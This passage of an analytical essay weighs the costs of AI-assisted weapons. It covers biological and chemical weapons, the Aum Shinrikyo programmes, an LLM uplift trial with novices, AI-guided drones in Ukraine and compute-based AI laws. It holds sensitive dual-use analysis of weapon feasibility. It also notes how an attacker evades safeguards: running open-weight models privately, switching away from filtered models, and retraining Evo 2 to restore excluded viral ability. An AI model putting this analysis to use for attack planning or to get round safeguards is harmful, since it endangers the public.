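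Two other sources allow a rough correction. New Zealand Press Association's *Horrors Beyond Control Of Mankind*, a newspaper report from the week of publication, gives the experts' estimates of the investment each type of weapon requires over several years. Carnegie Endowment (2001) repeats a UN comparison of the area a single bomber could affect.

| Weapon | Investment | Area affected by one bomber | Investment per square kilometre |
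|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | $5–10 billion | 300 km² | $17–33 million |
| Chemical | $1–5 billion | 60 km² | $17–83 million |
| Biological | $1–5 billion | 100,000 km² | $10,000–50,000 |

Biological weapons are still the cheapest per square kilometre, but they cost $10,000 or more instead of $1. The $1 may be an estimate of what one more attack would cost a country that already has the weapons. At that price, an attack on 100,000 square kilometres would cost $100,000, at most a ten-thousandth of the investment. A state could spread the investment over many attacks, but a group planning one attack could not.

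The UN experts also warned that the area receiving an effective dose might be much smaller than 100,000 square kilometres, because airborne agents lose their ability to infect. A worked example elsewhere in their report gives about 5,000 square kilometres, which would raise the investment to between $200,000 and $1 million per square kilometre. Area is also a poor measure of harm. In the UN comparison, the nuclear bomb kills 90% of unprotected people in its area, while the biological weapon kills 25% and makes another 50% ill. The experts called comparisons between classes of weapon "hazardous" and "often futile", because an army cares whether a weapon achieves a particular military purpose.

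According to the newspaper report, the UN experts concluded that chemical and biological weapons were not a cheap substitute for other kinds. The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls the idea of a "poor man's atomic bomb" a long-standing myth. But the UN experts thought any developing country could acquire a limited capability. They estimated that civil defence for a developed country of 100 to 200 million people would cost more than $15–25 billion, at least three times the attacker's investment, and would still not guarantee full protection.

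The cost of a state programme is a poor guide to what terrorists would have to spend, because they don't need a squadron of bombers. The best evidence of what they would have to spend comes from a Japanese cult.

### What Aum Shinrikyo got for its money

On 20 March 1995 members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016). The cult had also tried to make biological weapons. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study of the cult's chemical and biological weapons programmes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published as *Aum Shinrikyo* (CNAS, 2011). His team interviewed senior members of the cult, some of them on death row.

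Aum had thousands of followers, including trained scientists, and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Dozens of people worked on its chemical weapons, and a commonly quoted estimate of its spending on them is about $30 million. If that estimate is right, the Tokyo attack and an earlier one in Matsumoto, which killed eight, cost about $1.4 million per death and $5,000 per injury, though many of the injuries were slight.

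The biological programme began in 1990, and the cult was still attempting attacks in 1995. None of them is known to have killed anyone, so the programme had no finite cost per success. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, describes the programme as the most extensive discovered outside a state, and concludes that repeated failure did not deter the cult. Anyone estimating how many attacks a group will attempt therefore can't assume that it will give up when a rational investor would.

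Danzig attributed the difference between the two programmes to the kind of skill each needed. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a suitably trained chemist can "follow the recipe". Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, lacked the right experience even though he had trained in the neighbouring field of virology.

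But Aum is only one case. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that analysts have few cases to work with and that the biological failure has received little attention. The cult also made mistakes that another group might avoid. Danzig's team compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, with most chambers empty but some loaded.

### Tacit knowledge and organisation

To explain failures like Aum's, the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the main obstacle to biological weapons is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and from colleagues. Living organisms are sensitive to their surroundings and to how people handle them, so they behave unpredictably. Someone who has read an accurate description of a procedure may still be unable to make it work, or to tell why it failed.

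Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* draws on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. It finds that bioweapons programmes are slow and expensive, and that they rarely achieve the expected results, however much a government spends. This is a problem for any estimate that starts from the price of equipment, because if skill is the main constraint, a programme that doubles its equipment budget may be no closer to a weapon.

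Organisation matters because skill is spread among several people. One team has to pass its work to another, and the product has to keep working outside the laboratory. Knowledge also disappears when staff leave or managers keep teams apart. An earlier article, also titled *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), finds the same obstacles in smaller programmes, including South Africa's and Aum's. Secrecy makes these obstacles worse by limiting whom people can consult.

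Secrecy can raise a project's cost by making it take longer. Suppose ten specialists, each paid $100,000 a year, could finish a project in three years if they could talk freely to others in their field (the numbers are invented). Their pay would total $3 million. If secrecy doubled the time they needed, it would add another $3 million in pay, even with the same equipment bill, and give the police three more years to find them.

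AI might ease this difficulty, because someone afraid to consult a colleague can ask a chatbot instead, and running an open-weight model privately leaves no record with an AI company. But according to a summary of Ouagrham-Gormley's view by George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, AI tools do not remove the knowledge barrier, because they create new problems that take new expertise to solve. She also thinks that thorough knowledge of civilian biology does not easily turn into skill with weapons.

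An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs compares the warnings about AI to predictions made since the 1980s that one new technology after another would let untrained groups make biological weapons. It argues that access to technology was never the main obstacle. This record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions, but it can't settle the question for AI. The earlier technologies made particular tasks easier, whereas a chatbot can also look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong. Researchers can test whether such advice can replace a skilled colleague.

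### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran such a test in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

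Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had five tasks that simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence but produced nothing dangerous. Hong and colleagues set the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose the supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

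| Result | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Estimated effect on a typical task | | | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

The main result, in the first row, shows no sign that AI helped. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, or 148 hours. At that average, the AI group worked about 2,850 hours per success and the internet group about 2,250. With only nine successes in total, the difference could easily be due to chance.

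The last row comes from a statistical model that combines results from all five tasks and allows for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. It gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least somewhat. Hong and colleagues added this analysis because few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance. If the true ratio were 1.42 and nothing else changed, the cost per success on a typical task would fall by about 30%. At the ends of the interval, it would rise by 35% or fall by 62%.

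The model's estimate for the core sequence is a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing 1.42 would imply that AI nearly triples the chance of completing three tasks, which is too high because people who do well at one task tend to do well at the next, and because AI has less room to help with a task that most people complete anyway.

AI did seem to help people get started and get further. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. The AI group also finished the cell-growing task about six days earlier. With more than eight weeks, someone might turn such progress into a finished result, but the trial could not measure that.

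### Why the trial doesn't rule out uplift

The trial was too small to reliably detect even a fairly large effect on the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%, but the actual rates were far lower. Given the internet group's results, a trial of this size would usually find no significant difference even if AI doubled the odds of success, because it would have only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that large.

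The participants also used models from mid-2025. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks of the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 came out four days before the end. Some of the participants' difficulties came from weaknesses in the models. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong supplies, and beginners couldn't recognise the mistakes. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology tools have since reduced such errors, and warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate of what the strongest AI can do.

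Other difficulties may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. The AI group came to see AI as less useful during the trial, while the internet group increasingly believed that AI would have helped them. People who used AI more did not do better on the cell-growing task.

The trial also left out several complementary costs. Participants were given a furnished laboratory and all the materials, and they did the tasks separately, some in simplified form. They did not have to set up a laboratory in secret, find suppliers, join the steps into one project, or produce or deliver a weapon. If AI cannot help with these things, the trial's ratio overstates the reduction in the full cost, for the same reason that automating one step yields only a limited saving. The trial misses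 part of AI's effect if AI helps a great deal with finding suppliers and planning a project.

The trial also tested only individual beginners. A well-funded team of trained scientists might gain more from AI, because experts can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. Or it might gain less, because experts already know much of what AI could tell them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, was one of the trial's two funders and had a representative on the advisory board. The funders had no authority over the design, and Hong and colleagues registered the main comparison before the trial began. These precautions make the trial more credible than most evidence in this field.

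### RAND's two positions

RAND has published work on both sides of the argument. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had small teams role-play planning a biological attack. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, while others could also use a chatbot. Experts then judged how workable the plans were, and there was no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

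The study measured only planning. A chatbot could have improved a plan without making the attack feasible, or helped with laboratory work without improving the written plan. The study also used chatbots from 2023 and a small number of teams.

In a 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey argue that AI companies underestimate the danger. They dispute the assumption that weapons work depends on skills nobody can put into words. In their view, people can describe much of this knowledge in text, and determined individuals without formal training have completed difficult technical projects. They also examined conversations with three models from 2024 and judged that the models could guide a user through demanding laboratory work.

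Brent and McKelvey had no comparison group, so their conversations can't show how much AI adds to what a determined person could learn elsewhere. The evidence in the two publications is compatible, because chatbots may have had no measurable effect on plans in 2023 and still have given useful laboratory advice a year later. The disagreement is over how much good advice helps someone who has never done the work.

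The trial by Hong and colleagues gives each side some support. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, although the researchers had expected this to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. This supports Brent and McKelvey's claim that people can acquire some supposedly tacit skills alone, but it also shows that AI was not necessary for that task, which limits the marginal risk there. Over 90% of participants in both groups failed to complete the whole sequence, even though they had better conditions than a group working in secret would have. That result is closer to what Ouagrham-Gormley would predict, although some of the failures came from wrong information about DNA, which better models may correct.

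### Data as a hidden cost

Besides chatbots, the AI models that matter here include those scientists train on molecules or genetic sequences, which can propose new designs. Running such a model may cost very little, but only because somebody has already paid for the laboratory work that produced its training data.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how a drug-discovery company used its software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours on the company's own computer, the software proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new.

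The computing cost almost nothing. The company already had the software and the staff who understood it, and the software had been trained on toxicity measurements that other scientists had made over many years. An outsider without these would have had to find or pay for them.

The researchers made none of the molecules, and predictions can be wrong. A chemist would have to make and test the molecules to find out which were toxic. If that cost $1,000 per molecule (an invented figure), checking all 40,000 would cost $40 million. An attacker could check only the most promising ones, but would still need a skilled chemist, a laboratory and a way to deliver the chemical. The list also includes known weapons, and a group that cannot make an existing nerve agent gains little from the design of a new one, so the marginal risk may be small.

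Because models need data, developers can limit what a model can do by leaving some data out of its training. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, and its partners trained Evo 2, an open-weight model released in 2025, on genetic sequences from across all of life. They left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and reported that this made the model perform poorly on them. Excluding the data cost little, and the alternative of filtering a model's answers works only while the developer controls how people use the model.

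How long the protection lasts depends mostly on whether others can get the data. Much of the data that Evo 2's developers left out is public, and a skilled group with the weights could train the model further. Outside researchers have found that such training can restore some of the missing ability. Withholding public data therefore adds work and expense for an attacker but doesn't make the capability unavailable. The protection lasts longer for unpublished results, because an attacker would have to repeat the experiments.

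For this reason, proposals from 2026 concentrate on new data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February, suggests "Biosecurity Data Levels", modelled on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Most biological data would stay open. Controls would apply to a narrow class of data that could teach a model how to make pathogens more dangerous, and would be stricter for riskier data.

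Keeping data restrictions narrow matters because the same data can help scientists develop vaccines and track outbreaks. Suppose restricting one dataset prevents $20 million of expected harm a year and costs researchers $5 million in delays (both figures are invented). Extending the restriction to ten more datasets that are much less useful to an attacker might prevent another $2 million of harm but cost researchers another $50 million. Nobody has measured the harm prevented or the cost to researchers well. Analysts would have to estimate how much each dataset improves a model, what it would cost an attacker to recreate, and how many legitimate scientists would lose access or have to wait for permission. Governments have also considered controlling biological models by the amount of computing used to train them, with a lower legal threshold than for other models.

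### From evidence to safeguards

AI companies use this kind of evidence to decide when a model needs stronger protection. A company's safety policy describes a level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, and lists the safeguards required for a model that reaches it. The company then tests each new model with questions about biology and chemistry, asks experts to judge its advice, and sometimes runs a trial to measure how much it helps people. No single test covers everything from planning to delivery, so staff have to judge whether the results together show that the model has reached the threshold.

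OpenAI's policy has two such levels for biology and chemistry. A model is "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, which could make existing weapons available to more people. It is "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to create a dangerous new threat. Evidence about novices, such as the trial by Hong and colleagues, bears mainly on the "High" level.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards under its policy at the time. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons, though it had not established this. In one of Anthropic's trials, people using the model scored about 2.5 times as high on written plans for acquiring a weapon as people with only the internet. OpenAI took a similar precaution when it treated ChatGPT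 agent as "High" in July 2025 and GPT-5 as "High" in August.

The written-plan result is larger than the estimate of 1.4 from laboratory work, but the two are not directly comparable because the studies measured different things and had different participants. A company that relied only on written tests might overestimate how much a model helps in a laboratory, but a laboratory trial takes months, and by the time it ends the company might have a newer model to test.

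Safeguards can be worth their cost even before the evidence of danger is conclusive. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a model adds a tenth of a percentage point to the yearly probability of a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected damage is $10 million a year. Safeguards that cost $2 million and prevent most of that damage are worth having, even though the company thinks the model is probably harmless. The calculation depends heavily on the size of the catastrophe and on a probability that nobody can measure, so two careful companies could reach different decisions.

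The main safeguards are filters, which block or flag dangerous conversations, and tighter security, which makes the model's weights harder to steal. As with propaganda, neither does much against an attacker who can switch to an equally capable open-weight model. Filters also burden legitimate users, because a biologist studying a disease may ask many of the same questions as somebody who wants to spread it. Companies can reduce that burden by giving vetted scientists fuller access, as OpenAI does for cyber defenders, but a student or a small laboratory abroad may find it hard to qualify.

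## Drones guided by small AI models

Some attack drones in Ukraine carry a small AI model that steers them for the last few hundred metres of flight. One Ukrainian company's version costs $100 or less, including the camera and computer. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that in a war between major powers, small models like this can matter more than the large general-purpose models that American policy has focused on, because they make it cheap to destroy expensive equipment.

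Most of the evidence concerns first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from an onboard camera, often until the drone crashes into its target. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and that by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year.

### The cost-exchange ratio

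Military analysts compare the two sides' spending using the cost-exchange ratio:

cost-exchange ratio = what the attacker spends ÷ what the defender loses or spends to stop the attack

A ratio below 1 means the attack costs the defender more than the attacker. The attacker's spending must include the drones that missed, so for a single target this spending is the cost per success.

A drone's estimated cost-effectiveness depends heavily on which of the defender's costs the analyst counts. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* puts the price of a Shahed, a long-range drone that Russia launches in large numbers, at about $35,000. Fewer than 10% hit their targets, so each hit costs Russia more than $350,000. That is more than the value of a $200,000 building (an invented figure), but Ukraine also pays to shoot drones down. If Ukraine fired a $100,000 interceptor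 at each drone, Russia would spend 35 cents for every dollar Ukraine spent, even if no drone got through. If the interceptors cost $5,000, Russia would spend $7 (both interceptor prices are invented). CSIS considers the Shahed the most cost-effective munition in Russia's strike arsenal despite its low hit rate, because Russia can afford mass launches almost daily, which wear down Ukraine's air defences.

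### Cost per hit with and without guidance

The fullest published figures for FPV drones come from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. It gives a price of $50 to $100 for a guidance module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. Amir (2026), in *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500*, describes a "$500-class" drone called the Vyriy 15. That price already includes AI guidance, so the table probably overstates the cost of a guided drone by adding the price of the module.

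| Drone | Price | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance, typical pilot | $500 | 10–20% | $2,500–5,000 |
| No guidance, highly skilled pilot | $500 | 30–50% | $1,000–1,670 |
| With guidance | $550–600 | 70–80% | $690–860 |

A $500 drone without a guidance module that hits 15% of the time costs about $3,330 per hit. With the module, the drone costs $600 and hits 75% of the time, which lowers the cost per hit to $800. The module would pay for itself even if it raised the hit rate only to 18%. The saving is smaller for a highly skilled pilot who already hits 40% of the time without guidance, at $1,250 per hit.

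Guidance matters most against cheap targets. Suppose a tank is worth $2 million and a truck is worth $2,000 (both values are invented). Guidance lowers the cost-exchange ratio for the tank from 0.0017 to 0.0004, but the tank was worth attacking anyway. For the truck, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 0.4, so the truck becomes worth attacking. Small companies and little-used software become worth attacking for the same reason when AI makes hacking cheaper.

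A hit may not destroy the target. CSIS notes that guidance gets a drone to a tank but not necessarily to the tank's weakest point. If a tank took three hits to destroy, destroying it with guided drones would cost $2,400, still a small fraction of the tank's value.

The hit rates are less certain than the prices. CSIS also says guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, but an increase from 15% to 75% is fivefold. If guidance only tripled a 15% rate, each hit would cost about $1,330. Some of the people interviewed sell these systems and may be optimistic. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, says in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective". The interviews also took place when guided drones were rare. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it produced nearly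 2 million drones of all kinds.

A trial by Ukraine's defence ministry provides some independent support. According to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, drones from seven companies had to fly 2 kilometres, lock onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed. A drone that hits 75% of the time has an 84% chance of passing, so six out of seven is about what one would expect. If every company's drones hit only half the time, the chance of six or more passing would be about 6%. The published rules don't mention jamming or enemy fire, so the trial is weak evidence of hit rates in combat.

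The ministry also says that the number of hits by AI-guided drones rose tenfold between January and September 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. Hits would also rise tenfold if Ukraine launched ten times as many guided drones and their hit rate stayed the same.

### Why a small model is enough

FPV drones often miss because the pilot loses control near the end of the flight. CSIS reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers, which drown out the pilot's radio signal within about 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and video delays make a moving vehicle hard to hit.

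A guidance module avoids these problems by taking over before the drone reaches the jammer. The pilot flies towards the target, selects it on the screen and flips a switch. In The Fourth Law's module, one algorithm follows the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps refining the target's outline. NPR watched a test in which the pilot let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to a moving car. The company says that its module takes over 500 metres from the target, outside the range of the portable jammers, and that a person always chooses the target.

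Guiding a drone requires fast image processing on a cheap computer inside it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* explains that predictable, specific tasks, such as homing in on a target, need little processing power or memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with five million parameters takes up about 5 megabytes. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would have to run in a data centre, and a jammer could cut its link to the drone. Small models can also be more accurate. Ukrainian teams that analyse drone footage found that several specialised models did better than one comprehensive model.

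Gupta and Reddie, citing the CSIS research, state that Ukraine runs small models at scale on Nvidia's Jetson Orin computers, each about one-fourteenth as powerful as an Nvidia H200 data-centre chip. The CSIS case study that describes these computers is about the Vector, a reconnaissance drone. Ukraine had more than 500 Vectors. A module that sells for $100 or less probably uses a weaker chip, which would strengthen Gupta and Reddie's argument that these weapons need little computing power.

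### Costs that the price of a drone leaves out

Each flight also incurs costs for the pilot's time, transport and explosives. If these add $300 per flight (an invented figure), a hit costs $5,330 without guidance and $1,200 with it. Leaving them out understates how much guidance saves, because a less accurate drone needs more flights for each hit. Guidance also reduces training time. CSIS says that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, while flying an FPV drone by hand takes much more practice.

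Operators also risk being killed. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, warned that Russian attacks on operators' hiding places had led to more deaths, according to Forces News. A guided FPV drone still needs somebody to fly it to the target area.

Training data and software are mostly fixed costs. Ukraine's defence ministry relied on volunteers and private companies to label images of Russian equipment, and its developers test new models on separate images of camouflaged and partly hidden vehicles. When the Russians change their camouflage and decoys, developers have to collect new footage and retrain the models. Fitting a module to a new type of drone can also take weeks. Suppose all this costs $5 million a year (another invented figure). If it is spread over 10,000 guided drones with a 75% hit rate, this adds $667 to the cost of each hit,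 nearly doubling it, but over a million drones it adds less than $7.

Supply chain problems can raise the price of parts. China has banned the sale of key drone components to Ukraine, and CSIS's *Drone Saturation* says that Russia's Shaheds depend on Western electronics and Chinese parts. An outright shortage would be a bigger obstacle than a higher chip price, which alone is unlikely to make guidance uneconomic. At the midpoint hit rates, a guided drone remains cheaper per hit than an unguided one until it costs $2,500, so the price of the module could rise twentyfold, from $100 to $2,000.

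### How defences change the hit rate

Guidance helps drones that would otherwise miss, but it doesn't protect them from being shot down. Some of Ukraine's long-range drones navigate without GPS by comparing camera images with stored satellite images. Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine’s deep strikes hit their targets* (2025), an account of a RUSI report, says that Ukraine must still launch 100 to 150 drones at a defended industrial site for about ten to get through. At up to $80,000 each, the drones for one attack cost as much as $8 million to $12 million, or $0.8 million to $1.2 million for each one that arrives, and the damage may be negligible. The cost-exchange ratio of such an attack could easily be above 1.

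These attacks also need a lot of human work. An operator of the Lyutyi, one of Ukraine's main long-range drones, told CSIS that for each mission he receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages, written by analysts he doesn't know, and that he still steers the final approach mostly by hand.

Hit rates change as both sides adapt. Petriv's *Russia's Drone Strikes Triple in Effectiveness, Ukrainian Officials Warn* cites Ukrainian air force figures showing that about 15% of Russian drones reached their targets between April and June 2025, up from 5% in the previous three months. If the drones cost $35,000 each, the cost per hit fell from $700,000 to about $233,000. Hit rates can also fall. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* reports that the FP-1, one of Ukraine's main long-range drones, had gone through a "long and steep decline" in effectiveness before showing signs of recovery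 in 2026.

Decoys raise the cost of hitting a real target without lowering the recorded hit rate of 75%, because hits on decoys count as hits. If half the tanks that pilots select are inflatable, the cost of hitting a real one doubles to $1,600.

### Attacks on civilians and by non-state groups

These hit rates come from two armies that jam each other's signals, so they may not apply to attacks elsewhere. Most civilian areas have no jammers, so an unguided drone would probably hit more often there and guidance would add less. If the unguided rate were 60% (an invented figure), a hit would cost $833 without guidance and $800 with it, and guidance would matter mainly to attackers without flying skills.

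A small group also lacks much of what makes Ukraine's drones cheap. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) puts the country's capacity at 10 million drones a year, and Ukrainian engineers learn from thousands of combat flights. A group planning a few attacks would have to spread its development costs over a few drones, and it would still need explosives. Copying a captured module is difficult because Ukrainian companies encrypt their software. But Ukrainian engineers build on free, open-source vision software that anyone can use.

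The cost-exchange ratio is also a poor measure of harm to civilians, because it compares sums of money. A group that wants to kill people won't be deterred if its drones cost more than the property they destroy. Drones can also do harm without hitting anything. The Institute for the Study of War reports that the Ukrainian government temporarily closed part of a highway to civilians because of the threat from Russian FPV drones. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a system error on a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could endanger civilians or friendly forces.

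### Judging AI weapons by their effects

Gupta and Reddie use the economics of drones to criticise American policy, which has often measured a model's danger by the amount of computing behind it. They think this measure leaves out the systems that armies are most likely to use as weapons. Their examples are Ukraine's drones and Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to recognise radar and missile equipment on American and allied warships. The dataset shows that somebody was interested in building such a model, but not that a working weapon exists.

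Their alternative starts by defining an AI system as weaponised if somebody intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, or to gain an "asymmetric advantage in conflict". A system also counts if it has an "objective immediate capability" to do these things, whatever its developer intended, or if it gives material help to someone doing them. The word "immediate" is meant to protect ordinary research, so a crop-monitoring model would not count if it needed substantial retraining to find military targets.

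Gupta and Reddie consider an AI system strategically significant if it lets one side destroy the other's forces for a fraction of what the other side must pay to defend or replace them. They consider the United States especially exposed because it relies on expensive ships and aircraft. The definition does not depend on the size of the model. They base this on the law of armed conflict, which requires states to review new weapons according to their expected use and effects as well as their physical form.

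Gupta and Reddie propose applying the definition through continuous tests of what people can do with the available data, algorithms and computing. A company that wanted to export a new chip would have to lend it to the testers, and a company with a large private dataset for training generative AI would have to provide a representative sample. Independent researchers would then build the best systems they could and run them on dangerous tasks. A military test might measure how well a system recognises vehicles when its camera is damaged or somebody is jamming it. If the tests showed that mid-range chips were enough for a dangerous task, the government would immediately change its export limits. They would keep computing thresholds but base them on test results.

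One reply is that general models pose different dangers. A drone's guidance model cannot find flaws in an operating system or advise a novice in a laboratory, but one general model may be able to do both, and its developer may not know everything it can do until after training. A rule based on computing power at least identifies such models early. In cyberattacks, the largest general models have been clearly the best at building exploits, so the lesson from drones doesn't apply there. Gupta and Reddie's own definition also covers these models because it includes any system that can generate exploits for unknown flaws. The case for testing small models is therefore a reason to add to the rules on large ones rather than drop them.

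Small models are also hard to control by any method. According to CSIS, the American company Skydio first wrote its tracking software for consumer drones that filmed athletes, and later adapted it for military use. It is unclear whether the original software had an "immediate" military capability. If it did, the definition would cover many harmless products. If it did not, a developer could stay outside the definition until shortly before using the software in a weapon.

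Effects-based tests are also hard to administer. Ukraine's trial covered seven companies and one scenario, while LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) reports that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones. The trial was also easier to organise than a safety test would be, because the companies wanted to prove that their weapons worked, whereas a company seeking an export licence would want its product to look harmless. A safety test's results would also soon be out of date, since the cost of imposing damage depends on the defender's jammers, decoys and interceptors as much as on the model.

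Gupta and Reddie concede that companies could tailor their systems to the tests, and that central testing could become a bottleneck that favours those with the best access. They propose independent evaluators and published methods, with narrow exceptions for security. But the researchers would have to build systems good at dangerous tasks in order to test them, and somebody would then have to protect those systems from theft.

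## Laws that set thresholds in dollars and computing power

Gupta and Reddie criticise a type of rule that governments have used since 2023. Legislators who want extra care taken with dangerous AI models have to specify which models the law covers, often before anyone has tested them. They usually do this with a quantity that a company can calculate itself, such as the number of operations used to train a model, the cost of that computing, or the company's yearly revenue. An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and the largest training runs take more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros).

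### The rules and their status in late 2026

| Rule | What it covers | Status in October 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data are mainly biological sequences | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Tell the government about training plans, security and safety tests |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Have a safety plan and a means of shutting the model down |
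| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10^25 operations | In force; these duties began in August 2025 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, keep the model secure |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety practices, report serious incidents |
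| New York RAISE Act, as passed | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing, and some distilled copies | Legislators replaced its text before it took effect | Have a safety plan, report incidents |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish safety practices, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit |

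Only the EU AI Act and SB 53 are in force. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he thought smaller specialised ones could be just as dangerous. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the three enacted state laws use the same two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million.

Under the amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate (2026), anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a detailed safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and pay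 a share of the regulator's running costs. New York can fine these large companies up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but the section that sets those fines doesn't mention smaller developers.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from January 2027. A year later, they must also have a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The audit is the main way the act differs from the other two state laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

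New York and Illinois also define a "catastrophic risk" by the size of the harm: a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes information that anyone can find in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the legal term for a general-purpose AI model). This is a test of marginal risk against a baseline without modern AI, so a company can't argue that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer, though it can argue that the information was available in a library book.

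### The price of 10^26 operations

DeepSeek's method of multiplying chip-hours by rent can also turn an operations line into money:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × hourly rent

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. If a chip can do 10^15 operations a second, runs at 40% utilisation and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. On the same assumptions, a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 costs $14 million, and one at the executive order's biological threshold of 10^23 costs $139,000.

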